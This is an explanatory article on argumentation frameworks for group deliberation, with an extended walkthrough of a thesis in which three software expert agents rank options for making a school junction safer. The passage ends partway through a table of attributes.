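# Using argumentation to support joint decisions by people and software agents, with traffic networks as the main example

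## How a group decides by exchanging arguments

In computer science, argumentation is a method of reaching conclusions by laying out the reasons for and against a claim, recording which reasons count against which others, and working out which can still be accepted. It began as a way for programs to reason with incomplete information. Since about 2000, researchers have also applied it to groups that must decide together what to do. The members may be people, software agents (programs that pursue goals of their own by proposing, arguing, ranking or acting), or both. Argumentation suits decisions about roads because a change to a street affects many stakeholders, the people and organizations that live with the result or are responsible for it, and they tend to disagree both about what the change would do and about which of its effects matter most.

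In an invented example, Mill Lane runs past a primary school, and the council is deciding whether to close it to cars. A parent, a shopkeeper and a traffic engineer from the council meet to discuss it.

### Deliberation, persuasion and negotiation

In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types, according to the starting situation, what each participant wants and what the dialogue is for. If the parent asks the engineer how many cars use Mill Lane, she is seeking information. If none of the three knows and they set out together to find the answer, that is an inquiry. If she has made up her mind and tries to convince the shopkeeper, that is persuasion. Dividing twelve parking spaces between residents and customers is negotiation, and a shouting match in which people vent old grievances is an eristic dialogue. The sixth type, deliberation, starts from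 a need to act, and its participants decide together what to do. Walton describes the types as normative models, which real conversations need not match, and many meetings mix several of them.

*A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) distinguishes deliberation more sharply from persuasion and negotiation. Unlike in persuasion, nobody enters a deliberation committed to an answer. Participants also share what they know and prefer, whereas a negotiator may do better by withholding it. Hitchcock and colleagues say that people who withhold this information are negotiating, whatever they call it.

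By sharing what they know, people can find an option that none of them could have argued for alone. Suppose the parent knows that nearly all the children arrive within half an hour, the shopkeeper knows that his customers come after ten, and the engineer knows that the council already owns a movable barrier. Together, these facts support a short closure each morning. Hitchcock and colleagues conclude that designers should drop the common rule that a software agent may put forward only what its own arguments support. Under that rule, the group might never consider its best option.

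Their definition seems too strict for a real street, where the shopkeeper has a living to protect. *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, by Kok, Meyer and colleagues, allows personal interests into deliberation, provided that everyone accepts a common goal and argues for proposals by showing how they serve it. That is closer to how a council meeting works. It also means that someone has to settle the common goal beforehand, and "make the school gate safer" would steer the discussion differently from "make Mill Lane work for everyone".

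Walton, Toniolo and Norman, in *Dialectical Models of Deliberation, Problem Solving and Decision Making*, point to another difference between deliberation and persuasion. The issue in persuasion stays fixed, so anything said off that issue is irrelevant, whereas the possible answers in deliberation may change along the way. Their example is a couple choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when the shop owner brings out a tub of cherry. They separate three forms: a dilemma, where the group decides whether or not to do one thing; a static decision among a fixed list of options; and a dynamic deliberation, where options and sub-questions are added or dropped as circumstances change. "Should the council close Mill Lane?" is a dilemma, but it becomes a dynamic deliberation once somebody thinks of closing the road for half an hour. Walton and colleagues argue that most formal models inherited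 too much from persuasion and handle such changes badly.

### From opening the question to confirming the choice

Hitchcock and colleagues proposed what they call the first formal model of deliberation. McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons present it more fully in a journal article, *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, and later writers usually put McBurney's name first. The model has eight stages, which might run as follows on Mill Lane.

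1. Open: the engineer asks what to do about Mill Lane, and at least one other person joins.
2. Inform: the participants discuss the question itself, their goals, any constraints (the fire brigade needs access), relevant facts, and the perspectives from which to judge proposals, such as danger to children, trade and cost.
3. Propose: the parent suggests closing the lane all day. The shopkeeper suggests doing nothing.
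4. Consider: they assess each proposal from each perspective. All-day closure does well on danger and badly on trade.
5. Revise: the parent changes her proposal to a closure at the start and end of the school day.
6. Recommend: one of them asks the others whether they accept a particular proposal.
7. Confirm: everyone states their acceptance again, as a commitment.
8. Close: the participants announce that they are leaving.

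Hitchcock and colleagues use "perspective" for what is more often called an attribute, a property of the outcome that matters to someone. An option is a set of compatible actions put up for decision, where an action is one thing the council can do. For example, a barrier together with a new loading bay is one option. Doing nothing is also an option, represented by the empty set.

Participants may move between the eight stages almost freely and return to them as often as they like, subject to a few rules. The dialogue opens only once. Some informing must come before any proposal, and a proposal must come before anyone considers, revises, recommends or confirms. Confirmation can follow only a recommendation, and once it succeeds the dialogue must close. Anyone who wants to reopen the matter has to start a new dialogue. The freedom to return to earlier stages comes from the philosopher Harald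 Wohlrapp, who held that a good reply to an objection is often to alter the proposal. The parent does this at the fifth stage, instead of refuting the shopkeeper or giving in to him.

The stages rely on a set of permitted moves and a public record for each participant, called the commitment store. Participants can propose a statement without committing to it, but asserting it adds it to their store. Anyone may then ask for a justification, and the speaker must either withdraw the statement or defend it in a small persuasion dialogue inside the larger one. A participant may say "I prefer a short closure to no closure" only after someone has asserted an evaluation of each option. This rule gives opponents an evaluation to dispute, which a bare preference would not. It is an early form of contestability, a person's ability to challenge a step in the reasoning and thereby change the result.

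The model is weakest in how it ends a deliberation. Hitchcock and colleagues require unanimity, for simplicity, and leave majority voting to later work. In their example, about the health risks of mobile phones, one participant proposes banning sales and another proposes doing nothing. The participants assess the ban for risk and cost, then consider limiting use instead, but are told this is impractical. The example stops when one participant states a preference for the ban over limits on use, before the group reaches a recommendation. Kok and colleagues object that the model leaves conflicts more or less indeterminate, because it regulates who may say what and when but does not work out which proposals have withstood the objections. Walton, Toniolo and Norman observed in earlier work that a natural deliberation may succeed without a decision, and they proposed criteria for when to stop arguing.

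### Which arguments survive

Most researchers turn to Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, for the missing step. The paper ignores the content of arguments and considers only which arguments attack which others. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation between them. It forms a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows.

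Suppose the meeting about Mill Lane has produced these arguments.

- A: Close the lane at school times, because children will then be safer.
- B: Leave the lane open, because the shops depend on customers who come by car.
- C: Closure will push cars onto Station Road, where more children cross, so children will not be safer.
- D: During a one-week trial closure, the council's count found no extra cars on Station Road.

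A and B attack each other, since the council cannot do both. C attacks A by denying its factual premise, and D attacks C.

Dung builds his theory from two notions, conflict-freeness and defence. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. Dung calls such an argument "acceptable" with respect to the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, which means that someone could hold it as a position against every objection raised.

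Two semantics, or ways of choosing among admissible sets, matter here. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. Every framework has at least one and may have several. The grounded extension is unique and more cautious. In a finite graph, we can find it by starting with the empty set and collecting every argument that the set defends, which at first means those that nothing attacks. We then collect everything that this new set defends, and repeat until the set stops changing. In Dung's notation, if F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S.

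Before the engineer mentions the trial, the only arguments are A, B and C. Nothing attacks C, so C is in the grounded extension. C attacks A, which is B's only attacker, so C defends B and B is in the extension too. The grounded extension is therefore {B, C}. This is also the only preferred extension, so the lane stays open under both semantics.

When D is added, nothing attacks it, so F(∅) = {D}. D defeats C but does not defend A and B against each other, so F({D}) = {D}, and the grounded extension is {D}. *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, would label D in, C out, and A and B undecided. The two preferred extensions are {A, D} and {B, D}. In the first, A attacks B in return and D defeats C; in the second, B attacks A in return. Grounded semantics does not settle whether to close the lane or leave it open, whereas under preferred semantics both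 are positions a reasonable person could hold. An argument that survives under the chosen rule is called accepted, so which arguments are accepted depends on the rule.

Sometimes the two semantics differ in a more useful way. Suppose the council must choose between a barrier and a raised crossing, so the cases for them attack each other. Either project would need money, so both cases also attack the argument "spend nothing on Mill Lane this year", which attacks "set aside part of the works budget". The grounded extension is empty, but "set aside part of the works budget" belongs to both preferred extensions, because the case for either project defeats the argument against it. Baroni and colleagues call this pattern floating acceptance. A committee that noticed this pattern could reserve the money now and continue to argue about the barrier.

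These calculations need a finished graph, so someone must first decide what counts as one argument and where the arrows go. Baroni and colleagues stress that this step is far from trivial. If the arrow from C to A is left out, the worry about Station Road no longer affects the result, even though no one has answered it. Dung's scheme also treats every attack as equally effective, while other systems give arguments numerical strengths.

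### Facts and priorities

Whether the group should be cautious or let both positions stand depends on what the conflict is about. C and D are epistemic arguments, which are about what is or will be the case. A and B are practical arguments, which support or oppose an option because of its effect on something people want. In *Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation*, Baroni and Giacomin (2018) attribute conflicts about facts mainly to uncertain or incomplete information, and conflicts about action to people's inability to achieve all their goals at once.

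Prakken, in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, turned this into a rule that applies the cautious grounded semantics to facts and the permissive preferred semantics to actions. His example is John, a lecturer who has promised to give a talk in a distant town on the day he wants to finish a paper. He could travel by car or bus, but he cannot write in either. If he has no reason to rank the talk above the paper, he may rationally pick either one. Then a friend mentions a train, on which he could write, and another friend warns of a rail strike. If John trusts them equally, he would be foolish to set off for the station just because he prefers to believe the trains are running. On this view, a rational agent identifies every defensible action whose factual support is secure and chooses among those.

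In the Mill Lane example, suppose the residents of Station Road made their own count during the trial week and found many more cars. Call this argument E. It and D attack each other, so ordinary preferred semantics now yields three positions: {A, D}, {B, D} and {B, C, E}. Closure is still defensible, but only for someone who chooses to believe the council's count. Prakken's method first computes the grounded extension of the whole graph, which is empty. It then deletes every argument attacked by an epistemic argument that the grounded extension does not defeat. This removes D and E because they attack each other, C because D attacks it, and A because C attacks it. Only B remains, so the lane stays open.

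This result favours leaving roads as they are, because a disputed fact blocks the option that depends on it, and the option that depends on forecasts is nearly always the change. People who oppose a change can therefore block it by keeping the facts in doubt. Prakken reports a related objection from Trevor Bench-Capon, another researcher in the field, that an agent whose every option rests on disputed facts could not rationally do anything. One possible answer is to attach probabilities to the facts and calculate which action does best on average. Prakken accepts this where the numbers are available, but often they are not. Another is to show people all the defensible arguments and let them choose. He thinks this blurs an important distinction, because a conflict of fact gives people a reason to investigate further. For example, John can phone the railway company, and the council can pay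 for a third count.

No count can settle the conflict between A and B. The parent and the shopkeeper can agree on every fact, including that closure would make the gate safer and cost the shops some trade, and still rank safety and trade differently. Prakken accepts an arbitrary choice between such options. That may be enough when a lecturer is deciding how to spend a Friday, but a council would have trouble defending a coin toss. It needs a further procedure, and Kok and colleagues mention agreement, a vote or an authority. Value-based frameworks build the ranking into the graph by letting an attack fail when the argument under attack serves a more important value. Both approaches leave open whose ranking counts.

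### What software can do in the group

Software can join such a group in several roles, which call for different safeguards. As an expert, it supplies forecasts and measurements, so its arguments are mostly epistemic. In a model of a school junction in Porto, three software agents have this role. As an assistant, it works for one person. The TRAINS project built an assistant for a rail-freight scheduler in the 1990s, and Hitchcock and colleagues note that it treated the scheduler's goal as paramount. The scheduler and the machine each began with their own plan, so their exchange was closer to mutual persuasion than to deliberation.

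Software acting as a moderator keeps the record, shows which objections are still unanswered and may decide whose turn it is. Two early systems for groups, Zeno in land-use planning and the Risk Agora in environmental regulation, are closest to this role, since their designers meant them to support discussion among people. Software can also act as a stand-in for someone who is absent. Hitchcock and colleagues compare a stand-in to a shopping agent that acts on its owner's preferences in a market. But people revise their proposals as they deliberate, so the parent's stand-in would have to judge whether she would accept half an hour of closure when she had asked for a whole day. Hitchcock and colleagues include a mechanism for revising proposals among the seven that an automated participant needs, but they don't explain how the agent would work out what its owner would accept. In the third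 role, decider, the software picks an option and people abide by it.

*Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, a 2003 chapter by Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues, argued against handing over that last role because practical questions are open-ended. A doctor choosing a drug weighs a short, known list of factors, such as efficacy, side effects and cost, and a program can set out the pros and cons of each drug. In public policy, there is no known limit to what might be relevant, and the goals themselves may be unclear or in conflict. Even the factual part grows quickly. A decision on a proposed expressway requires facts about the area today, the likely consequences of building, and how those would change with each design change. Stakeholders also rarely agree on probabilities, which weakens the case for leaving the answer to a calculation.

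The chapter's more distinctive proposal is that a decision-support system should deliberate with its users, not just advise them. Girle and colleagues say that good advice comes in terms the decision maker understands, with access to the information and reasoning behind it, and with room to discuss whatever is unusual about the case. Suppose a program recommends closing Mill Lane from 8.15 to 9.00. An advisory system stops there, but a deliberating system lets a shopkeeper reply that his only delivery of the day comes at 8.30. The program can add this fact, and its recommendation may change. Explanation alone would not achieve this. *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009) distinguishes arguments that help to select an alternative from arguments that justify a choice already made, and a system can produce good arguments of the second kind without being able to take the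 shopkeeper's reply into account.

Girle and colleagues also warn that people tend to grant automated systems authority uncritically, and that after long use they can stop noticing a system's peculiarities. They recommend that the interface offer at most three or four options, with the arguments for each, and clearly leave the final decision to people. Deciding by exchanging arguments saves work, since a group need answer only the objections that someone actually raises. This is risky when the decision concerns a public street, because the residents of Station Road may not be there to object.

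The chapter proposes a design and offers no trial showing that joint deliberation leads to better decisions. It gives two reasons why such a trial might be difficult. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a council had followed advice it ignored, and a system for managing a dam in a 200-year flood may face its real test only once in two centuries. The evidence the chapter cites concerns how people receive advice. In a trial of a program that helped doctors decide which patients needed screening for genetic risk of breast cancer, some doctors said they would rather not have its recommendation immediately, because they wanted time to work out how to tell the patient.

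## Three expert agents argue over a school junction

Girle and colleagues described what a deliberating decision-support system should offer but did not specify one in detail. *An argumentation model for deliberation in heterogeneous multiagent systems* (Nora, 2015), a master's thesis from the University of Porto, specifies one down to the individual messages. In a large departure from their proposal, its software agents argue with each other and the user gets the result. The thesis includes a complete dialogue about a road junction beside a school and prints every argument and score, so a reader can change one and trace the effect on the recommendation.

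The junction is loosely based on a real place in Portugal. Streets A and B each come from a residential area and meet Street C, which leads to the highway. The school has one gate on Street A and another on Street B. In the morning, parents drop their children at one of the gates and carry on to work, so queues build up at the crosswalks. Traffic is slowest on Street A because it ends at a stop sign. Last year there were three accidents involving pedestrians near the gate on Street A. Accidents tend to happen at quieter times, when drivers take less care and children cross Street A during breaks and at lunch to get to a cake shop.

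### The agents and the eight stages

One agent, the initiator, acts for the user, which in practice might be a local government. It brings together three expert agents, for mobility, environment and finance. Nora imagines that different organizations would build the experts. For example, an environmental protection agency might maintain the environment agent. The dialogue has eight stages and takes 146 messages.

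1. Reunion: the initiator looks up suitable experts in a directory and asks for their help.
2. Input definition: the initiator supplies a traffic simulation of a normal weekday, along with facts that the simulation can't hold. The budget is 1 million euros, the population will grow by about 0.8% a year, and fine particles in the air are close to the European limit. The initiator also fixes how the experts must treat uncertain outcomes.
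3. Issue discovery (optional): the experts look for problems and rate their severity from 0 to 1. The mobility agent gives the danger at the gates a 1, and the environment agent gives the particles 0.5.
4. Question formulation: the initiator asks how to make the gates safer while also trying to improve traffic flow.
5. Exploration: the experts state their goals, propose actions and say which actions are incompatible.
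6. Discussion: they put forward options and argue about them. Doing nothing must come first, as the standard of comparison.
7. Evaluation: each expert sends the initiator its own ranking of the options.
8. Finalization: the initiator combines the rankings and reports to the user, who can end the dialogue or change the inputs and restart from an earlier stage.

Nora loosely based the idea on the eight-stage model of McBurney and colleagues. Nora's rules always produce a ranking, possibly with ties, instead of requiring unanimity.

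The exploration stage produces six goals. The mobility agent wants fewer accidents, short waits at the junction and acceptable traffic flow on the streets. The environment agent wants tolerable levels of air pollution and noise, and the finance agent wants to stay within the budget. Each goal belongs to a value, which is a broad concern such as safety or mobility. Each expert ranks the values, and all three put safety first and their own speciality second. An expert uses its ranking to decide how much the others' goals matter to it.

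The experts propose nine actions between them and mark two pairs as incompatible: lights and bridges at the crosswalks, and lights and a roundabout at the junction. That leaves 288 options, of which the experts examine three in their dialogue.

- D1: do nothing.
- D2: replace both crosswalks with pedestrian bridges.
- D3: a package of five actions. It puts traffic lights on the crosswalks, replaces the junction with a roundabout, and turns some of the street parking into drop-off lanes, with a new car park beside the school. It also includes a safety campaign for pupils and a law requiring owners to fit older vehicles with emission controls.

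### How an option gets its scores

In Nora's model, a practical argument is a reasoned assessment of how well one option would meet one goal. It is written ⟨S, D, G, O⟩, where S is the set of epistemic arguments that support it, D is the option, and G is the goal. O lists the possible outcomes, each with a degree of satisfaction and a probability.

The first argument in the dialogue is about whether doing nothing can achieve the goal of fewer accidents. The mobility agent builds it from three epistemic arguments. The first is that the population is growing, so traffic is unlikely to decline. The second is that there were three accidents last year, so there will probably be at least as many if nothing changes. The third is that doing nothing therefore can't achieve the goal. The agent gives this option a single outcome of −1, with probability 1.

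On every goal, a score of 0 means that an option just meets the minimum, a negative score means that it fails, and a positive score means that it exceeds the minimum. Each expert chooses its own metric, the procedure that produces the score. For accidents, the mobility agent uses only three values: −1 if they stay level or increase, 0 if they decrease and 1 if any further accident is very unlikely. The finance agent scores an option by the euros left over, and the environment agent scores noise by how many decibels it is below a recommended limit of 55.

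For traffic, the mobility agent converts level-of-service grades into numbers. These grades come from the US Highway Capacity Manual and run from A to F. The thresholds below come from the thesis. A road also gets an F whenever demand exceeds its capacity.

| Grade | Speed on a street, as % of free-flow speed | Average wait at a roundabout or a junction without lights (seconds) | Average wait at a junction with lights (seconds) | Mobility agent's score |
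|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | over 85 | up to 10 | up to 10 | 1 |
| B | 67–85 | 10–15 | 10–20 | 0.6 |
| C | 50–67 | 15–25 | 20–35 | 0.2 |
| D | 40–50 | 25–35 | 35–55 | −0.2 |
| E | 30–40 | 35–50 | 55–80 | −0.6 |
| F | up to 30 | over 50 | over 80 | −1 |

In the morning rush, drivers from Street A wait 40 seconds on average at the stop sign. That wait is graded E, so doing nothing scores −0.6 on waiting. The thresholds are more lenient at traffic lights because drivers expect to wait there. A 30-second wait therefore meets the goal at a light but not at a stop sign.

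For flow, the agent averages the two streets' scores. Street A moves at 25% of its free-flow speed (F) and Street B at 45% (D), which gives −0.6 again. Averaging can hide a failure, because if Street B improved to a grade of A while Street A stayed at F, the average would be 0 and the goal would count as met.

Hosseinzade, Volker and Evans (2024), in *Swapping Level of Service for Vehicle Miles Traveled*, describe level of service as the longest-standing and most commonly used measure in US studies of transport impact. VTA's *Revising Transportation Analysis Practices* says that it measures the delay drivers experience, and that policymakers and researchers have blamed it for car dependency and sprawl. Since July 2020, California agencies have instead had to judge the transport impact of new projects by how much extra driving they would cause, according to the California Office of Land Use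 and Climate Innovation's *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*. But SSTI's *Moving from LOS to VMT is more complicated than it might seem* (2024) concludes that so many procedures rely on level of service that probably no single alternative can replace it.

This matters for the school because two of the six goals measure drivers' delay, and none measures how long a child waits at a light or takes to climb a bridge. SSTI also reports California's reasoning that efforts to improve level of service usually lead to more driving. The simulation Nora describes can't show this effect because it uses the recorded routes of a normal weekday, so a faster road attracts no new traffic. An expert agent that follows California's rules might mark the roundabout down for the smooth flow that earns it a good score here.

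Only the agent that set a goal may score options against it. The other experts can't submit a rival score, but they can attack the facts that agent used to reach its score.

### Why the bridges lose their perfect score

The mobility agent first gives the bridges a 1 for accidents, the best possible score. It relies on two epistemic arguments, which we call P and Q.

- P: Bridges separate children from cars, so there will be no more accidents involving pedestrians near the gates.
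- Q: Since there will be no more such accidents, the bridges achieve the goal completely.

The environment agent objects with a third argument, R. Studies suggest that people in a hurry often avoid bridges because crossing takes longer, and children are less patient than most people, so accidents could still happen. P and R contradict each other, so each attacks the other. R also attacks Q because it contradicts Q's premise.

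In Dung's original scheme, P and R would each belong to a different preferred extension. Nora adds preferences between epistemic arguments. An attack succeeds for an expert unless that expert strictly prefers the attacked argument. All three experts prefer R to P, including the mobility agent, which put P forward. R therefore defeats both P and Q, and the practical argument that depends on them fails too.

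The mobility agent replaces its score with one that has two possible outcomes, 0 if some children avoid the bridges and 1 if nearly everyone uses them. It marks both probabilities as unknown. It also proposes the safety campaign for pupils, which ends up in the five-action package. The objection therefore lowers a score and adds a new action to the discussion.

R cites unnamed studies, but there is evidence for its claim. ITDP (2024), a transport policy institute, reports observations from Pune and Erode in India, where 85% to 95% of pedestrians kept crossing at street level although there was a bridge. *Pedestrian Crossing*, guidance from the road safety organization iRAP, also says that people may avoid bridges with a lot of steps. However, iRAP still rates bridges and underpasses above crossings with signals, putting their effectiveness at 60% or more, against 25–40% for signals.

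The three-value scale for accidents can't represent that difference, because it gives 0 both to a measure that prevents a quarter of accidents and to one that prevents more than half. The new score may also be too high. The mobility agent says accidents would "definitely decrease", but the option removes the crosswalks, and if children in Portugal behaved like the pedestrians in Pune and Erode, most would cross the road without one. The agent would then have to add −1 as a third possible outcome.

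The experts in this dispute end up agreeing, but Nora has a strict rule for disputes that don't end in agreement. A practical argument counts only if it belongs to every preferred extension of every expert. Otherwise, the option gets the same score on that goal as doing nothing. If one expert had still preferred P to R, and the mobility agent had not revised its score, the bridges would have received −1 for accidents, the score for doing nothing.

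This resembles Prakken's treatment of disputed facts, but Nora's rule also removes disputed harms. Suppose the mobility agent rejected the finance agent's estimate for the traffic lights in favour of its own. The finance agent's assessment of the package would then no longer count, and the package would be given the do-nothing balance of 1 million euros, as if it cost nothing. This case does not arise in the dialogue, and the finance agent could avoid it only by finding an estimate that everyone accepts. Nora concedes that requiring every expert to agree is somewhat restrictive, and suggests that an absolute majority might be enough.

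### From scores to a recommendation

The finance agent adds up the package as 300,000 euros for the crosswalk lights, 250,000 for a car park with 50 spaces and 250,000 for the roundabout. It assumes that the EU will pay for the emission controls. A 10% margin brings the total to 880,000 euros and leaves 120,000. The total omits the safety campaign and uses minimum prices for the lights and the roundabout.

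The table shows all the scores. An asterisk means that no expert assessed the option on that goal, so it gets the same score as doing nothing.

| Goal | D1: do nothing | D2: bridges | D3: package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | −1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Short waits at the junction | −0.6 | −0.6* | 0.6 |
| Acceptable traffic flow | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tolerable air pollution | 0 | 0* | 1 |
| Tolerable noise | 5 | 5* | 5* |
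| Within budget (euros left) | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 120,000 |
| Goals met | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The bridges meet four goals because the initiator has told the experts to judge uncertain outcomes by the worst case, so "0 or 1" counts as 0. Nora never adds the scores because the rows use different units and share only the zero point.

Each expert compares two options by three criteria, using the next one only if the last leaves a tie.

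1. It prefers the option that meets more of its own goals.
2. If either option fails some of its own goals, it compares them on those goals, starting with the most important.
3. It compares them on everyone's goals, again starting with the most important.

When several goals are equally important, the option with the better score on more of them wins.

The mobility agent needs only the first criterion, since the package meets all three of that agent's goals, the bridges meet one, and doing nothing meets none. All three options meet both of the environment agent's goals, so it moves to the third criterion. It considers accidents first, where the bridges and the package tie at 0 and doing nothing is worse, and then air pollution, where the package is best. The finance agent also considers accidents first, but its second concern is money, so it prefers the bridges to the package and the package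 to doing nothing.

To combine the rankings, the initiator first counts how many of the six goals each option meets. The package wins with six, followed by the bridges with four and doing nothing with three. If two options met the same number, the initiator would take a vote. Nora allows any ranked voting method that permits ties, and demonstrates the Borda count, in which each expert gives an option one point for every other option it ranks strictly lower. Here a vote would also have chosen the package, by 5 points to 4. If two options remain tied after the vote, the system reports them as equally good.

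Nora counts the goals each option meets before holding a vote, to protect minorities. An option that most experts like might be catastrophic for one of them, and a vote could override that expert's objection. An option that meets every goal meets everyone's minimum, even if it is no one's favourite. This argument works as long as such an option exists. The thesis has no separate category for hard limits, such as a legal maximum or a fixed budget, because Nora thinks goals with a minimum level can represent them. Breaking a limit therefore lowers an option's joint count by one goal, the same as missing any other target.

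A footnote in the thesis gives an example in which counting goals and voting pick different options. Two experts have five goals each. Option A meets all five of the first expert's goals and two of the second's, option B meets one and four, and option C meets none and three. Counting goals picks A, with seven against five for B, while the Borda count picks B. The example also shows how little counting goals protects a minority, since A wins although the second expert ranks it last.

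### What happens when the inputs change

Nora doesn't vary the scores in the school dialogue. The results below come from applying the thesis's rules to changed inputs and do not appear in the thesis. Each cell gives the figures for doing nothing, the bridges and the package, in that order.

| Change | Goals met | Chosen by the joint rule | Borda points if the experts simply voted |
|---|---|---|---|
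| None | 3, 4, 6 | Package | 0, 4, 5 |
| The package overruns the budget | 3, 4, 5 | Package | 1, 4, 4 |
| The package overruns, and the finance agent has three goals instead of one | 5, 6, 5 | Bridges | 1, 4, 4 |
| Experts judge uncertainty by the best outcome | 3, 4, 6 | Package | 0, 5, 4 |

The package would exceed the budget if it cost about 14% more than the estimate, which could easily happen because the estimate relies partly on minimum prices. It would still meet five goals against four for the bridges, so the system would recommend a scheme the council could not pay for. The finance agent would rank the package last. A vote would have taken that ranking into account and produced a tie, whereas counting goals overrides the finance agent's objection in this case.

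The finance agent could get a better result by splitting "stay within the budget" into three goals: spend no more than 1 million euros, avoid borrowing and take no money from other projects. The bridges would then win by six goals to five, although nothing about the streets or the council's finances has changed. With two finance goals, the bridges and the package would tie at five each, and the vote would tie as well. The initial count also depends on how the agents divide their goals. If the mobility agent merged its separate goals for waiting and flow, the over-budget package would drop to four goals and tie with the bridges.

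People who set weights by hand face a related problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models them as starting from equal weights within each group of attributes and adjusting too little, so the weights depend on how the attributes were divided. Nora's joint rule uses equal weights without adjusting them. The protocol rejects a goal only if someone has already stated the same one. Otherwise, the initiator can delete the goal or the experts can dispute it, in a discussion that Nora leaves to whoever builds the system. Splitting a goal has no effect when one option meets every goal, so the printed dialogue doesn't reveal the problem.

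A worse consequence of equal counting is that the system can recommend a scheme that leaves the gates as dangerous as before. Suppose we remove the crosswalk lights and the safety campaign from the package, and accidents then stay at three a year. The remaining roundabout, drop-off lanes, car park and emission controls fail on accidents but meet the other five goals, so this smaller package beats the bridges by five to four. The system would recommend it even though all three experts rank safety first and the initiator asked how to make the gates safer. Even the mobility agent would prefer it, because it meets two of that agent's three goals and the bridges meet only one.

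The user could avoid some of these results by marking certain goals as limits and discarding any option that breaks one before counting begins. If the budget were a limit, a package that exceeded it would be discarded and the bridges would win, however many goals the finance agent listed. Someone would have to decide which goals to treat as limits, and each expert agent would have a reason to argue for its own.

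The last row of the table concerns attitudes to uncertainty. Judging an option by its worst outcome is called maximin, and judging it by its best is called maximax. Under maximax, the bridges score 1 for accidents and the package still scores 0. Two of the three experts, the environment and finance agents, rank accidents first, so both now prefer the bridges. The bridges would also win a vote by 5 points to 4. The joint rule still picks the package because it depends only on whether a score reaches 0.

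Very little optimism is enough to change the experts' minds. The thesis also describes Hurwicz's rule, which gives the worst outcome a weight of α and the best outcome a weight of 1 − α. (Nora prints a minus sign between the two terms, where the rule needs a plus.) For the bridges, this gives α × 0 + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 − α, which is greater than 0 unless the expert is completely pessimistic. If the probabilities were known, the experts would instead use expected utility, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone uses the bridges would give a score of 0.01, enough for both agents to prefer them. The agents compare the most important goal first and move on only after an exact tie, so a tiny advantage on accidents outweighs any difference in air quality or cost.

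The thesis also discusses minimax regret, a rule that compares how much worse each option would do than the best alternative in each possible situation, and picks the option whose largest loss is smallest. Nora finds it hard to use here because different options may have different numbers of outcomes.

The choice of options matters as much as the choice of rule. In the dialogue, the agents compare one action, the bridges, with a package of five. If the bridges replaced the crosswalk lights in the package, the total cost before any margin would be exactly 1 million euros. The balance would then be 0, which meets the budget goal, so the new package would meet all six goals and tie with the old one. With the 10% margin, it would cost 1.1 million euros and miss the budget goal. The finance agent adds this margin to the cost of the package but not to the cost of the bridges, and no other expert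 objects.

### Who controls the dialogue

The initiator has a great deal of power. It chooses the experts, the question and the rule for uncertainty. It decides the order of turns and when the discussion ends, and it can cut a turn short. It can also delete anything an expert has said and replace an expert that keeps disrupting the dialogue. The initiator's facts automatically prevail over any argument that those facts attack. The experts can't attack the facts, so if the user enters two accidents instead of three, no expert can correct the figure.

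Nora checks the protocol against a published list of 13 requirements for dialogues between software agents and concludes that it fulfils them all. The fairness requirement is that a system should treat all participants equally or make any differences explicit. The protocol gives the initiator special powers, but it meets this requirement because those powers are explicit in the rules.

The user also keeps some control over the result. The system shows each expert's ranking as well as the joint one, so the user would see that the finance agent preferred the bridges. The user can leave an expert's ranking out of the joint result while keeping that expert's facts, or change an input and run the discussion again. This lets the user contest the result, but no one else can. Nora defends the voting rules by appealing to democracy and fair participation, although the equal participants are three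 programs.

Parents, pupils, teachers and the owner of the cake shop cannot join the discussion. They are represented only as vehicles and pedestrians in the simulation and in any facts the user chooses to enter. Someone who knew the school might have asked why it doesn't sell cakes itself, or suggested a crossing guard at lunchtime. None of the nine actions deals specifically with the trips to the cake shop, although Nora attributes the accidents to them. Nora recognizes part of the problem and proposes, as future work, letting people step in while the agents are talking, for example to correct an argument or to split the discussion in two under different assumptions.

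Nora wrote the dialogue by hand to show how the rules work and asks the reader to assume that the simulation exists, so the waiting times and speeds are illustrative. The conclusions list a full decision-support system as the most obvious next step. Nora had begun work on two agents, one for traffic and one for the environment, that could change the inputs of the traffic simulator SUMO and read its results, but says this work is at an early stage.

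Working out which arguments survive should be quick. Nora cites methods that can generally find the preferred extensions of more than a hundred arguments in under a second on an ordinary computer. Giving the agents the knowledge they need to form arguments is more laborious. For example, someone would have had to tell the environment agent that children are impatient before it could object to the bridges.

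## What must be weighed in a road change, and who sets the weights

The dialogue about the school junction weighed six goals, all chosen by three programs. None covered how far a pupil without a car can travel, or what the council would pay to remove the roundabout if it turned out badly. An attribute that nobody lists has a weight of zero, however carefully the group ranks the rest.

### What belongs on the list

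The table gives a possible metric for each of eleven attributes and shows how the expert agents at the school handled it. The metrics for safety, delay and noise come from *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021), a study of transport projects around Amsterdam. For accessibility, de Vries, Hernández and Mouter (2025), in *The value of accessibility, health, safety, inclusion and sustainability*, asked residents of the same region about reaching key facilities within 15 minutes.

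| Attribute | A possible metric | At the school junction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Deaths and severe injuries a year | Three-value score for accidents |
| Delay | Travellers affected, and minutes each gains or loses | Level-of-service grades |
| Emissions | Tonnes of CO2 a year, fine particles at the gates | Score for air pollution |
| Noise | Households that traffic noise disturbs | Decibels below a limit of 55 |
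| Cost | Euros to build and maintain | Euros left in the budget |
| Accessibility | People who can reach key facilities within 15 minutes | No score |
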